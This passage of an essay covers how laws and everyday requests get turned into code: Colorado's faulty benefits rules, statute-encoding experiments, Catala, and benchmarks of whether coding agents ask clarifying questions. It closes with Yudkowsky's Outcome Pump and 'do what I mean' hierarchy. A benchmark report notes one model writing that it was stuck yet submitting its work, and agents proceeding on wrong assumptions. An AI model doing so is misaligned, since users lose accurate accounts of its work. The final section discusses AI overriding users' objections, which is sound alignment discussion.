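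*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) accepts both the theorem and the mismatch in Lemma 8.6. It takes the theorem as support for its own proposal to represent an ambiguous sentence by a set of candidate readings instead of a single one.

The textbook's definition of N has only one reading, and the translator knows what the author meant, but it may be unable to find out whether the number exists. So the theorem isn't really about the kind of ambiguity in "remove duplicates", where both readings are well defined and the translator doesn't know which one the person wants.

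## Laws and policies turned into executable rules

When a government turns a law into code, the people affected by the code did not order the translation and usually never see it. If a programmer or a machine wrongly fills in a detail the law leaves unstated, someone can lose medical care they are entitled to.

### Colorado's benefits system

In September 2004 Colorado launched a computer system that decided who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people with low incomes) and other benefits. State programmers translated the rules into tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them. The law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports that by April 2007 the programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. These are some of them:

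| What the system did | What the law required |
|---|---|
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | No such limits |
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | No such condition |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction didn't disqualify anyone unless a court found misuse of food stamps |
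| Ignored phone bills when working out food stamps | Phone bills counted as an expense |
| Gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours | Students had to work twenty hours a week |

The first four rules were too strict and the last was too loose. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, many because of rules like these. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months. The state also overpaid, and the federal government demanded that it repay more than $10 million for food stamps.

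Programmers can depart from a law without meaning to. Citron cites a federal rule that limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to further layers of exceptions, so a programmer may be tempted to encode only the three-month limit. A consultant's review in Colorado blamed some of the wrong rules on programmers who had misinterpreted policy. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), looking back at benefits systems of this period, says programmers more often embedded wrong rules by mistake or inattention.

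Other departures look more like new policy. The system required caseworkers to state whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required. Citron describes a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Under federal law, she can still count as homeless despite a short stay with someone else, and this can entitle her to more food stamps. If the system classifies her as not homeless, neither she nor the caseworker can find out whether the caseworker entered the facts wrongly, a programmer excluded everyone who stays with relatives, or the answer about begging counted against her.

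### Why the wrong rules lasted

Colorado tried the system in a few counties for only twenty days before using it across the state, and EDS did not test whether the encoded rules matched the law. The system also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. A refusal might give no more explanation than "Eligibility Denied", so an applicant couldn't tell that the rule itself was wrong.

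Caseworkers reviewed and finalized the decisions, but this didn't prevent the errors. Citron cites research showing that people trust a computer's answers, sometimes even when they suspect a malfunction. Some Colorado workers noticed problems and entered fictitious data to get around them. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. A workaround could help one applicant, but it left the wrong rule in place for later applicants.

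Even after a newspaper reported in May 2005 that the system was mishandling the benefits of cancer patients, programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. Citron's examples come from the programmers' notes on their corrections, which she obtained through a public records request. Wrong rules that nobody had yet found would not appear in those notes. She suspects that wrong rules in a less disastrous system could have stayed hidden for much longer.

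Citron wants agencies to publish their code, record every rule applied in a case, and test each system on unusual cases written by independent policy experts. She also argues that courts underestimate the value of examining the code. American courts decide what kind of hearing someone is owed by weighing its cost against the benefit of greater accuracy. Hiring an expert to examine a program can be expensive relative to one person's food stamps, but correcting the rule would prevent the same error in every later case at almost no extra cost.

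### When several people encode the same law

The experts who write such tests have to agree on the right outcome of each case, which can be difficult even for a speed limit. In an experiment presented at a 2013 Stanford conference, 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets from the same data, which included the speed limit and a car's exact speed during an hour-long commute. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anything from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

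The law left several details open because it was written for police officers, who catch only a few offences. A minute above the limit could count as one offence or as one for every reading. Drivers also expect some tolerance, and on hills the car exceeded the limit even with cruise control set to that speed. The programmers had to settle these questions themselves. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could write in an exemption for herself (Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013)).

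Legal training doesn't remove the differences. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act independently. They used Turnip, a language in which each rule has conditions and a conclusion that can be marked as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. In the first week, they encoded exceptions that allow fair use of a work for research, criticism, parody and news. In the second, after a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, they encoded provisions on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers then tidied both sets of files, for instance by making the tense and spelling of terms consistent.

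| Version | Average overlap in terms | Average overlap in rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, as submitted | 58% | 1% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 85% | 39% |

These figures overstate the disagreement because they compare the text of the encodings, not the decisions the encodings would produce. In Turnip, the rule `A | B => C` means "if A or B, then C". Writing it as two rules, `A => C` and `B => C`, has the same effect but counts as a difference. Much of the improvement from tidying must therefore be cosmetic. The effect of the meeting is also uncertain, because there were only three assistants and they encoded different provisions in the two weeks.

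Some differences did affect the meaning. The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two assistants encoded an obligation to consider these matters, but the third did not. One of the five is how much of the work someone copied, but only one of the three rules that Witt and colleagues print for this provision includes it. The other two assistants may have dealt with it elsewhere in their files.

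The difficulties were of several kinds:

- Vague terms, such as "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work.
- Unclear references, such as "the first-mentioned work", which send the reader back through the section to find out which work it means.
- Lists introduced by "include", which leave room for matters that the list doesn't name.
- Provisions whose meaning depends on another section, another statute or a court decision.
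- Questions that depend on the facts of a future case.

Prescriptive, self-contained rules were easier to encode. Agreed conventions help people combine and compare their work, but they can't show that a shared reading is right, since everyone will repeat any mistake in it.

### Who has the answer key

Courts have the final say on what a statute means, whereas a person who asks a machine to remove duplicates can settle what they meant themselves. An encoding of a statute is therefore only one reading of the law. Witt and colleagues explain that Australian courts cannot advise on the meaning of a provision before there is an actual dispute about somebody's rights. A later case with slightly different facts can also change the accepted reading. So an agency often has no correct translation to check its code against when it launches a system.

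Some readings are still indefensible. No reasonable reading of the law would have imposed Colorado's limits on cancer patients. In Australia, legal errors in the code of the "robodebt" system led to hundreds of thousands of demands for welfare repayments that people did not owe. The resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. Tests can catch errors like these because lawyers would agree on the correct outcome. Tests are much less useful where lawyers disagree, because the expected outcome is only the test writer's opinion.

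Smart contracts are programs that carry out agreements automatically, and some of their designers avoid the problem by treating the code itself as the agreement. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) points out that, under this principle, unexpected behaviour caused by a fault in the code counts as a feature. Support for the principle declined after an attacker exploited the code of TheDAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. People who apply for food stamps can't choose such terms, as people who sign a contract can.

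### Lawyer and programmer side by side

In French agencies, officials traditionally write a specification from the statute, and programmers turn that specification into code, often without looking at the statute again. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for law, describes this practice and argues that the division is artificial. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work together on one document, in which each piece of code sits beside the passage of law it implements.

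The structure of the code affects how easily a lawyer can check it. For example, a US tax rule lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of profit from their taxable income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. An ordinary program might merge the two paragraphs into one calculation. In Catala, a lawyer and a programmer can write the first limit as the general rule and the second as an exception, each next to its own paragraph of the law. The lawyer can then check a small piece of code against a few lines of law, and the programmer knows which code to change if the legislature amends one paragraph.

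M++, a language for French tax law, follows the same principle. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the language as aiming to reproduce how the tax code works, clause by clause, as well as its results.

Following the statute's structure makes omissions easier to see. If the food-stamp rule's six exceptions each had their own place in the document, a missing one would leave a visible gap. But following the structure doesn't settle what a clause means. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, report that people used to regard encoding as a largely literal exercise, and that recent research questions this. A lawyer and a programmer who place "sufficient acknowledgment" next to a line of code still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

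Pairing a lawyer with a programmer plausibly helps, since the lawyer understands the statute and the programmer can explain what the code does. *Catala* bases its account of the old process on interviews with lawyers and programmers in a French administration. Stronger evidence would come from giving the same statute to pairs and to teams using the old process, then counting the wrong rules each produces.

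### A model drafts and the owner reviews

Amazon sells a service that gives most of the drafting to a language model. The service, Automated Reasoning checks, became generally available in August 2025 and compares a chatbot's answers with an organization's written policy. It works roughly as follows:

1. The owner of the policy uploads the document and can describe the kinds of questions that people will ask.
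2. A language model extracts variables from the text, each with a description in ordinary language, and writes logical rules that connect them.
3. The owner reads the variables and rules and corrects any that look wrong.
4. The service produces example situations that the rules allow, and the owner judges whether each should be possible. The owner can also write test questions and answers, with the verdict each should get.
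5. If a test fails, the owner edits the rules or explains the problem in words, and runs the tests again.
6. Once the policy is in use, language models translate each chatbot answer into the same variables, and a solver compares it with the rules.

An answer is "valid" if it follows from the rules and "invalid" if it contradicts them. It is "satisfiable" if it is consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them. The service can also report that an answer is ambiguous when several translations of it disagree.

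Suppose a company's policy reads "Full-time employees who have worked here for more than a year may take parental leave". In simplified form, the owner might see:

```
isFullTime:      whether the employee works full time
monthsEmployed:  complete months since the employee's first day
rule:            isFullTime and monthsEmployed > 12  =>  mayTakeLeave
```

This rule is too loose in two ways that are easy to miss. Someone who has worked there for a year and two weeks has completed only 12 months, so the rule doesn't guarantee them leave. If the chatbot refused them, the verdict would be "satisfiable" instead of "invalid". The rule also doesn't exclude part-time employees, because it uses `=>` and not `<=>`. If the chatbot told a part-time employee that they could take leave, the verdict would also be "satisfiable".

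The owner can find both problems without reading logic if the right examples come up. A part-time employee on leave would reveal one, and a refusal after a year and two weeks would reveal the other, but an employee who has worked there for five years would reveal neither. The service therefore combines reading with judging examples, though the experiments on both methods suggest that owners will still miss some errors.

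Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is the company's own best-case figure. It measures how accurately answers are checked, not how often owners approve rules that don't match their policy.

The arrangement suits a company's own policy better than a statute. The company can decide what "more than a year" means and rewrite the policy if it is unclear. An agency that uploads a statute can't do this, because it doesn't own the text.

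### Language models and statutes

Some agencies may not wait for a careful process. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) describes understaffed state agencies that are trying out AI to administer benefits. One claimed its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If nobody can inspect the rules such a system uses, people denied benefits are in much the same position as those in Colorado.

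In Amrollahi and colleagues' study of Texas law, a researcher examined 25 machine-written formulas and found 21 faithful. Even if those 25 were a random sample, the true share of unfaithful formulas could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. A state's benefits rules contain hundreds or thousands of provisions, so even a 5% error rate would leave many wrong. The score also depends on one person's reading of the law, and the copyright experiment suggests that another reader might have marked some formulas differently.

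### When the law is vague on purpose

Better translators could have avoided most of Colorado's errors, but some legal language is vague for good reason. Legislators may use an open term so that a law still applies when technology changes, or so that courts can adapt it to unforeseen situations. Courts applying the Copyright Act consider whether a person took "reasonable steps" to prevent an infringement, and reasonable steps for a library in 1968 might not be reasonable for a website. A programmer who replaces the phrase with a checklist makes the law more precise than legislators intended.

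Citron draws on the legal distinction between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive safely. Rules are predictable and treat similar cases alike, while standards let an official take the circumstances into account. Software applies rules, so automating a standard turns it into a rule. She therefore argues that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, for instance when the law says an official "may" do something or lets people plead extenuating circumstances.

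Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) go further in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, arguing that governments should deliberately preserve some indeterminacy and inefficiency, partly to guard against perfect enforcement. The speeding programs give this argument some support, because a ticket for every reading above the limit fits the words of the law, but hardly anyone, including the people who wrote the programs, would want that.

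Leaving a term vague also has drawbacks, because caseworkers may interpret it differently and discretion can conceal prejudice. Citron acknowledges these drawbacks and suggests that software could list the factors an official should consider and require written reasons. Some vagueness is also a drafting mistake, and a translator can't always tell from the text whether it was deliberate. This is a reason to refer the question to someone with authority over the rule.

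American administrative law already limits who may turn a vague standard into a precise one. In a 1996 case that Citron cites, the Department of Agriculture read a requirement for an eight-foot fence into an existing regulation. An appeals court struck the requirement down. The number was an arbitrary choice that didn't follow from the regulation, so the department should have invited public comment first. If a programmer had entered the same number in a decision table, the public would probably never have known there was anything to comment on.

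Citron concedes that agencies couldn't hold a public consultation on every line of code. But they can identify the details the law leaves open, and have an official decide them and publish the decisions. A model could help by listing those details and showing cases in which the choice matters. Ease of automation may still influence what officials decide. Citron reports that in Massachusetts, technical staff dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

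The code can also leave a vague term for a person to decide. Witt and colleagues' assistants marked such terms with an asterisk, for example where someone must decide whether an acknowledgment was sufficient. The program then takes that person's answer as an input and applies the rest of the rule. This preserves the official's discretion only if the question comes from the law. Colorado's system also had caseworkers judge whether an applicant was a beggar, but no one with the authority to add that question to the law had done so.

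## When to guess, when to ask, and when to write it out

When a statute leaves a detail open, a programmer can ask an official. A machine that translates an everyday request could likewise ask the user about every unstated detail, but there can be dozens, and few people would answer that many questions. It makes more sense for the machine to guess some details and ask about others, depending on how likely a guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

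### Comparing the costs

For any unstated detail, a machine can guess silently, guess and disclose the choice so that the user can review it, or ask first. Let p be the chance that the guess is right and L the loss if it is wrong. Reviewing a disclosed guess costs r, and the reviewer notices a wrong one with probability q, the catch rate. Answering a question costs c. The expected costs are:

```
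guess silently:      (1 - p)·L
guess and disclose:  r + (1 - p)·(1 - q)·L
ask first:           c
```

With disclosure, the user always pays for the review, but suffers the loss only if the guess is wrong and the review misses it.

Suppose we measure guessing and asking in minutes of the user's time. Suppose also that the machine guesses right 98% of the time, that the user takes 0.2 minutes (12 seconds) to read a guess and notices half of the wrong ones, and that answering a question takes 3 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and the share of wrong guesses the user notices varies especially widely, depending on how the machine shows the guess.

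| Loss if the guess is wrong | Guess silently | Guess and disclose | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 100 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 1,000 minutes | 20 | 10.2 | 3 |

Guessing silently takes the least time if a wrong guess would waste less than 20 minutes, disclosing the guess if it would waste between 20 and 280, and asking if it would waste more. If the guess is no better than a coin toss, as with the requirements engineers' readings of "if", the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 11.2 minutes.

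The details in a request are rarely equally important. Suppose a request leaves 40 details open, and a mistake would lose 10 minutes on each of 36, 100 minutes on each of three, and 1,000 minutes on the last one. The expected time lost is 33.2 minutes if the machine guesses silently throughout, 24.6 if it discloses every guess, and 120 if it asks about everything. Choosing the policy that loses the least time for each detail reduces the total to 13.8 minutes, and most of the saving over silent guessing comes from asking a single question.

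Disclosure can be worthwhile even if the reader is careless. Whenever q is greater than r/c, which is about 7% here, disclosure is the best policy for some range of losses. But this assumes that the machine waits for the review and that correcting a mistake at that stage takes no effort. DWIM's message about `delete *` appeared as the deletion began, so even an attentive user lost files.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the choice between asking and acting into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and works out the best action given those probabilities. For each question it could ask, it estimates how much the answer would improve its action, averaged over the possible answers. It asks the most valuable question if the improvement is worth more than the user's effort, then repeats. In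 the notation above, a question that fully settles a detail is worth (1 − p)L, so the machine should ask when (1 − p)L exceeds c.

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it only chooses between asking and acting, so it leaves out disclosure, which is often the most efficient policy when the stakes are moderate.

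### What the comparison leaves out

Users sometimes give wrong answers. If they do so 1% of the time, asking takes an average of 3 + 0.01·L minutes, counting the loss L from wrong answers. When L is 1,000, that is 13 minutes, more than the 10.2 minutes for disclosure. If a user's answers are right less often than the machine's guesses, following them without checking them makes the result worse.

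Real people also leave out facts that a machine needs. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who each knew facts that a planning agent needed but its records lacked, such as that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. A language model simulating a user, with no special preparation, omitted it in 7% of replies.

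The values of r and c and the catch rate q also change with the number of details. A tenth question probably annoys the user more than the first, and someone reading a list of forty assumptions will check each one less carefully. But one answer can settle several details at once, as when a user says that all dates are in the British format.

The loss L tends to grow as the machine builds on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by giving agents incomplete instructions and supplying the missing information at different points in the work. In tasks where the goal was missing, at least one of three attempts succeeded in 78% of cases when agents learned the goal 10% of the way through, 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and 40% when they never learned it. Late information could even be harmful. Agents that lacked an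 input, such as which data source to use, succeeded in 33% of cases if they were never told and 25% if they were told near the end. The samples were small, so that last difference may be chance.

Some agents in the same study could ask questions themselves, and those that did tended to ask late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

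A machine may also be wrong about p. Suppose it estimates that it guesses right 98% of the time, but the true figure is 80%. At a loss of 100 minutes, it will choose disclosure, which it estimates will take 1.2 minutes on average. The true average is 10.2 minutes, while a question would have taken 3. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that well-calibrated starting probabilities are key to good decisions by agents that must spend resources to get information. Calibration is especially difficult when the machine has overlooked a reading, because its estimate of p then doesn't account for that reading.

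### Whether coding agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real reports of software problems after a language model had removed much of the detail. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full report, but they almost never did unless their instructions told them to.

In another test, the agents received full or shortened reports at random, with an invitation to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needless questions on 8% of the full ones. When it was told that asking questions was critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly it was encouraged. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on nearly every report, full or shortened, once the encouragement went beyond a simple invitation.

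Requiring models to ask questions raised their success rate on the shortened reports by up to 74% in relative terms. With this requirement, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

Newer models still miss many gaps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task is to count "quick" pit stops, without a definition of "quick". With complete information, four models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

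The drop is so large partly because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and because an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps. If it asked about each gap independently at that rate, it would ask about all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked about only 14% to 27% of the gaps and otherwise proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. When models did ask, only 26% to 57% of their questions concerned a real gap, depending on the model and the type of task.

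### Asking about the right things at the right time

Tang and colleagues tested whether agents ask about facts that matter. In a task about planning rides for two vehicles, the best plan depends on vehicle 1's deadline to be back by 10:00 but not on vehicle 2's deadline of 10:40, although both sound equally important. Not knowing the second deadline makes the plan no worse, so L is zero and no amount of uncertainty justifies asking about it. Across 43 tasks, four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered, but also 32% to 41% of those that didn't.

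Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (*Asking What Matters*, 2026) found that an agent's success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because the extra answers included material it couldn't use. Users also can't answer every question. Someone who reports a software fault can say which web address appears in the error message, but probably not which internal error-handling code failed. The researchers trained a small model to favour useful questions that users could answer. Coding agents that relied on its questions solved as many tasks with incomplete descriptions as those that relied on GPT-5's, with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

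Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, rewarding those that targeted a real gap and penalizing irrelevant ones. Training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks too, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a list of typical database gaps.

Simpler methods tend to ask too little or too much. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An older method writes several programs and asks whenever they behave differently, but many of its questions are unnecessary.

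The best time to ask questions is probably after looking around but before starting work. In the freelance software tasks of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 49% of the time when it finished asking questions before coding, but 26% of the time when it could keep asking as it coded. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may confuse new answers with assumptions already built into the code.

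But agents can't see every gap from the request alone. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database first. In the 2025 tests on shortened problem reports, the Claude Sonnet models often explored the code before asking anything. Claude Sonnet 4 learned about as much from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

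Even the best agents stop asking too soon. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, failed 33 of the 100 jobs. Agents ended the conversation with an average of 46% to 66% of the hidden requirements not fully revealed, depending on the model, though an agent could work out some of these from the files it had.

Most of these results come from simulated users, who may not behave like real ones. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) based the simulated users in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* on three kinds of people who appear in real conversations with coding agents. With precise users who knew what they wanted, an average of 45% of questions clarified at least one requirement, compared with 18% for vague users and 21% for users who changed their minds.

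Tang and colleagues compared simulated users directly with real ones. On 22 tasks, one agent's first plan was unworkable in 49% of sessions with their unprepared simulated user and 33% of sessions with people, so simulation doesn't always make an agent look better. After revisions, the plan was unworkable in 6% of sessions with the simulated user and 8% of sessions with people.

### Writing everything out

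A machine doesn't have to guess a detail that the user has written down. Other people can review a written specification, and it stays the same when a new version of a model would guess differently. If its author wrote it before seeing the program, it also originates independently of the program, as De Millo and colleagues demanded. Important details are therefore worth writing out, but writing out every detail may amount to writing the program.

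Gabriella Gonzalez makes this argument in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). If a document is precise enough for a machine to generate a working program from it reliably, she writes, it must turn into code or something very like code. Her main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that coordinates coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for it and suggests that people ask an agent to build their own version in any programming language. The document lists data fields one by one, contains long stretches of near-code, and gives this formula for how many milliseconds to wait before retrying after a failure:

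```
delay = min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), agent.max_retry_backoff_ms)
```

The wait starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time until it reaches a limit, normally five minutes. Whoever wrote this rule had to make the same decisions as a programmer.

The document is about a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code for Symphony, and it still wasn't detailed enough. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even after repairs, the program made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. This was one attempt, made in March 2026 in a less common language, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now. Her other example, which doesn't depend on AI, is YAML, a widely used data format. YAML has a very detailed specification and its own test suite, yet most of the programs that implement it don't fully follow the specification.

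Gonzalez also doubts that specifications save time. People traditionally wrote them before coding so that they would stop and think, and a company that adopts them to work faster will probably lose that benefit.

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of her post, one reader replied ironically that this is why they write only assembly language, the notation closest to the processor's own instructions, since otherwise software would decide how to use the processor's registers. Programmers do let compilers settle many details like this, but the programming language's rules fix what the program must compute, whichever registers the compiler picks. Nothing comparable constrains a language model that chooses between [1,3,4] and [1,2,3,4].

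A better reply to Gonzalez is that a specification can leave out how the program works. A specification for sorting only has to require that the output be in order and contain the same elements as the input. This is much shorter than most sorting programs, and every correct one satisfies it. Gonzalez's argument is stronger for programs like Symphony, whose behaviour consists of many small, arbitrary choices.

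Not every program needs a single complete specification. Panchekha, who works on formal specifications for web page layout, considers programs with one end-to-end specification unusual. Most have many specifications at different levels. A web page could have a formal rule that no button may cover the text, while its colours remain a matter of taste.

Gonzalez's opponents sometimes even treat the code as disposable. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* predicts that powerful tools will regularly re-create programs from their changing requirements, so that people maintain the requirements instead of the code. But a tool has to guess the unstated details again each time it rebuilds a program. Yang and colleagues found that a new model version was more likely to get worse at unstated requirements than at stated ones. If tools regenerate code often, users have more reason to write down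 the details they depend on.

### From a few tests to a full specification

Lahiri proposes a range of specifications, from which people choose according to how much reliability they need.

| Level | What it contains | What a machine does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Right outputs for particular inputs, such as [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4] | Runs the program on those inputs |
| Code contracts | Conditions in an ordinary programming language, such as a postcondition in Python | Checks them whenever the program runs |
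| Logical contracts | Conditions in a language such as Dafny | Tries to prove that they hold for every input |
| Domain-specific languages | A complete description in a notation made for one kind of task | Generates correct code from it |

A user might start with a few tests at the points where candidate programs disagree, as with TiCoder, and add stronger specifications where mistakes would be serious. Tests can also expose a faulty postcondition, and a good postcondition can be a step towards a proof.

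Even the levels that take less effort catch real bugs. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real ones from large Java projects. In bigger programs, an invariant can reduce how much people have to review. An invariant is a condition that must always hold for some piece of data, such as a calendar's appointments being in order. According to Lahiri, one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of conditions on individual functions.

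This comparison suggests choosing a level for each detail instead of one for the whole program. For a photo-sharing app, it might be worth proving that strangers can never see private pictures and writing a few tests of how it sorts albums, while leaving the colour of its menus unspecified.

A higher-level specification may be harder to check against the user's intent, because a logical contract is harder to read than a test. For high-stakes details, it therefore makes sense to combine a contract with a few examples that the user has judged.

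### Specification documents in coding tools

Many coding tools now work from specification documents in ordinary language, which fall outside Lahiri's range. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, organizes an AI's work around written requirements. Lahiri accepts that this makes code easier to trace to its requirements, but objects that no machine can check the code against them.

Chen and colleagues measured how much such documents help. Each of their 341 tasks starts with a request of about a dozen words for a game, a small app or a website. The full set of requirements behind a request has 193 items on average. GPT-5.6-Sol built the software from the request alone, from a requirements document it wrote without asking anything, or from one it wrote after questioning simulated users. Scores run from 0 to 1.

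| Type of software | Request alone | Document without questions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing a document before coding helped even though the user provided no new information. Nobody reviewed these documents, so the gain presumably came from working out the details first. Such a document can also disclose the model's guesses in sentences that the user can correct before any code exists.

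People can review these documents because they are in ordinary language. But ordinary language has no fixed rules of meaning to determine exactly which programs satisfy a document, so a machine can't check a program against it mechanically. A language model can usefully compare the document with the code and report differences, but it has to interpret the sentences first, and it may misread them in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

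People can't always tell whether two requirements conflict. In one of Trinh and colleagues' tasks, one requirement is to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security flaw, and another is to preserve every applicable rating. The researchers count this as a contradiction, but a program could perhaps store all the ratings and display only the strongest. If both requirements were formulas, a solver could usually determine whether any program can meet them. In a document with 193 requirements, somebody has to notice the possible conflict and then decide what the two sentences mean.

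A tool could combine the two forms by placing a test or a postcondition beside each important sentence, much as Catala places code beside the law. The user would review the sentence and a few examples, and the machine would check the program against the formal version. The machine would not check sentences with nothing beside them.

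## Whether advanced AI should act on what people mean or on what they say

An unchecked sentence in a requirements document may do little harm if it concerns the colour of a menu. The risk grows as machines become more capable, because they have more ways to satisfy the words of a request without giving the person what they want. Researchers who study advanced AI disagree about whether it should follow instructions as written or act on what it infers people mean.

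### A wish taken literally

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the danger of following a specification literally with a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to save their elderly mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the owner identifies her with a photo and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre as specified.

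The owner's specification was too loose. If they add a rule against explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a regret button that resets nearly every outcome in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam falls on the owner before they can reach it.

Yudkowsky argues that no list of such rules would be long enough, and that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". For example, the owner also cares about the mother's health and whether the rescue traumatizes her, and would accept the death of the family dog but not of another person.

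The more strongly the pump favours distance, the worse the result is likely to be. The chance of an outcome is proportional to its original probability times the chance that the pump doesn't reset it. Suppose firefighters had a 10% chance of rescuing the mother, and the gas main had a one-in-a-million chance of exploding. If the pump resets 99% of rescues and hardly any explosions, a rescue is still about 1,000 times as likely as an explosion. If it instead resets all but one in 100 million rescues, an explosion is about 1,000 times as likely as a rescue. A badly stated goal is therefore much more dangerous in a system that searches hard for the highest score than in one that mostly does what is usual.

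In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky objects to people citing the story as a claim that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. The pump in the story isn't an AI and understands nothing. His point was how much a goal has to contain before it is safe to pursue. A system could understand all of that without having it as its goal.

### Six levels of "do what I mean"

A system that understands people could supply many of the missing rules itself, much as Lisp's DWIM was meant to correct typing errors. Yudkowsky's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, distinguishes six levels of this ability. Its main example is an AI told to cure cancer. The last column below shows what people must trust at each level.

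| Level | What the system does | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | Proposes plans that may remove the cancer and kill the patient | Their own ability to spot every harmful side effect |
| "Do what you don't know I dislike" | Knows that health matters, so it plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts | That its list of what matters has no serious gaps |
| "Do what you know I understood" | Reports where it expects a different result from the one people expect | Its model of their beliefs, and its reports |
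| "Do what I know I mean" | Infers that the user wants the patient to be healthier | Its model of their motives |
| "Do what I don't know I mean" | Notices that some further fact might change the user's mind | Its prediction of what they would decide if they knew more |
| Extrapolated volition | Does what people would have asked for if they were as intelligent as the system | Its whole account of what better-informed people would want |

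People have to do all the checking at the lowest level and can do almost none at the highest. If the system reports that a plan will leave the patient unable to walk, the user can say whether that is acceptable. But if it acts on what a much more intelligent version of the user would want, the real user's objection is no longer decisive, because the system can attribute it to ignorance. Arbital therefore recommends that a system at the fifth level warn the user instead of acting on its prediction, unless people have strong reasons to trust its model of them.

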